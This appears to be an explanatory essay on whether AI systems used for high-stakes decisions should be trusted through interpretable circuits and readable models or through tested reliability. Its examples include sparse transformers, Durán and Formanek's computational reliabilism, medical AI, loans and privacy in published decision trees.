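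The researchers wrote 20 small tests with two possible answers, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each test, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The one for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another records which mark opened it, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the text. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

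Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, the two opening brackets of a list inside another list would put the average above it over ten tokens (0.2) but below it over 40 (0.05). Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long lists, a fault the original tests had missed. It did fail, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

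Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the leading systems. The researchers could not yet go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and keep the circuits readable. They studied three circuits closely, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work.

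*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. To learn about ordinary models, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a normal one, with a translator between them at each layer. When they changed which quotation mark the sparse model had recorded, the normal model became much more likely to use the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

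### Trust without inspection

Supporters of tested reliability argue that people don't need to follow a computation to trust it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, make this argument about computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good espresso from a reliable machine, unlike a lucky one from an unreliable machine, makes it more likely that the next cup will be good.

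Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. A researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, whether or not she can survey its steps. Goldman's theory would stop there, but they add that anyone who claims that a method is reliable must be able to give reasons. They name four sources of such reasons:

1. Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with the world.
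2. Robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways give the same result.
3. The history of the method's successes and failures.
4. Expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself.

This list is less useful for machine learning than for simulation. Programmers can check a climate model's code against equations from physics, but no equation defines pneumonia, so verifying a network that diagnoses it can establish only that the software multiplies its weights correctly. Agreement between models can also mislead, since fifty networks trained on the same X-rays might all have learned to recognise the same hospital's metal token. That leaves mainly validation and the track record as evidence of reliability.

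The bioethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on trials even when no one can explain why a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it helps. Theories of how a treatment works have often been wrong, so a plausible mechanism is a poor substitute for a trial. London thinks the same is true of a plausible explanation of a diagnosis, and he wants regulators to require evidence that a system is accurate at a specific task.

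### How far a track record reaches

A record of success supports trust only in similar conditions. Durán and Formanek accept this, since they expect a reliable process to remain reliable in "a similar situation". But with an opaque model, people may not know which differences matter. The pneumonia network did much worse on X-rays from Indiana than on those from New York, although they looked much the same to a radiologist.

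Testing can also miss rare failures. If a model makes no serious errors in n independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). After 3,000 flawless tests, a bank that uses the model for a million decisions could still face about 1,000 serious errors, even if nothing about its applicants changed.

Aspirin illustrates both the objection and the reply. Doctors could not tell from its long record in adults that it could harm children with flu or chickenpox. In the early 1980s, studies linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness, and doctors stopped giving it to most children without needing to know the mechanism. A defender of reliability can say that a hospital should likewise limit its claims about a model's reliability to the conditions it has tested, repeat the tests at every new site and keep checking outcomes. These steps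 would have caught much of what went wrong with Epic's sepsis model.

Tested reliability can replace explanation where mistakes are discovered and the damage in the meantime is tolerable. It works less well for a lender, which never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Drugs are also more stable than models, since a drug's molecule stays the same while a company may replace its model every few months. In the case of the bracket circuit, researchers who knew how the model counted could predict where it would fail before they had seen it fail there, which they could not have done from a record of its performance alone.

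*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) puts more weight on the people who use such systems. In one of its examples, a security system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and an operator who reviews the footage sees no weapon. Trained judgement helps here because the operator can check the answer herself, whereas a nurse who sees a warning that a patient will develop sepsis tomorrow has nothing comparable to check it against.

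An applicant may also want to point to the entry that the bank's model got wrong, and she can't do that if the bank tells her only that the model is right 95% of the time.

### What a readable model leaves unsolved

A readable model lets people see a bad rule, provided that they look and recognise it as bad, but the model can still become wrong when conditions change. The three rules from Broward County reflect how police there made arrests at the time, so they could be wrong in another county or after a change in policing. Linear models also err under distribution shift. The advantage of a readable model is that someone who hears about the change can work out which part of the model it affects.

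Publishing a readable model can also reveal private information. If one leaf of a published decision tree covers only the 93-year-old beekeeper, anyone who knows that she borrowed from the bank learns that she defaulted. Requiring at least 20 borrowers in each leaf would hide her in most cases, but if everyone in her leaf defaulted, the tree would still reveal that about each of them. Rudin suggests that privacy problems may be easier to detect in readable models. In this example they are, because the bank can find the leaf before it publishes the tree.

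### Loans, X-rays and conversation

For decisions based on tables of data, such as loans and bail, a readable model is the sensible starting point. Rudin considers a rule that would forbid companies to use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. She also makes a milder proposal, which would require companies to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The milder proposal suits the recent evidence better, because the difference in accuracy is negligible for some tables and large for others. People could then use the reported figures to debate whether a particular gain in accuracy is worth the loss of readability.

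Models that classify images can be made only partly readable. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical sparrow, and adding up the similarities. They were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. A radiologist could see if such a network had matched a metal token instead of a lung, but not why it rated two patches of lung as similar. A difference in contrast across the whole image might not show up in any patch. A hospital would still have to test the network on its own patients.

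Neither approach yet covers open-ended conversation. Sparse transformers are far too weak, and no list of test conditions can include everything people might ask. A narrower job is easier to test. A bank could use a language model only to copy figures from payslips into a form, check a few thousand entries against the payslips, and leave the loan decision to a scorecard.
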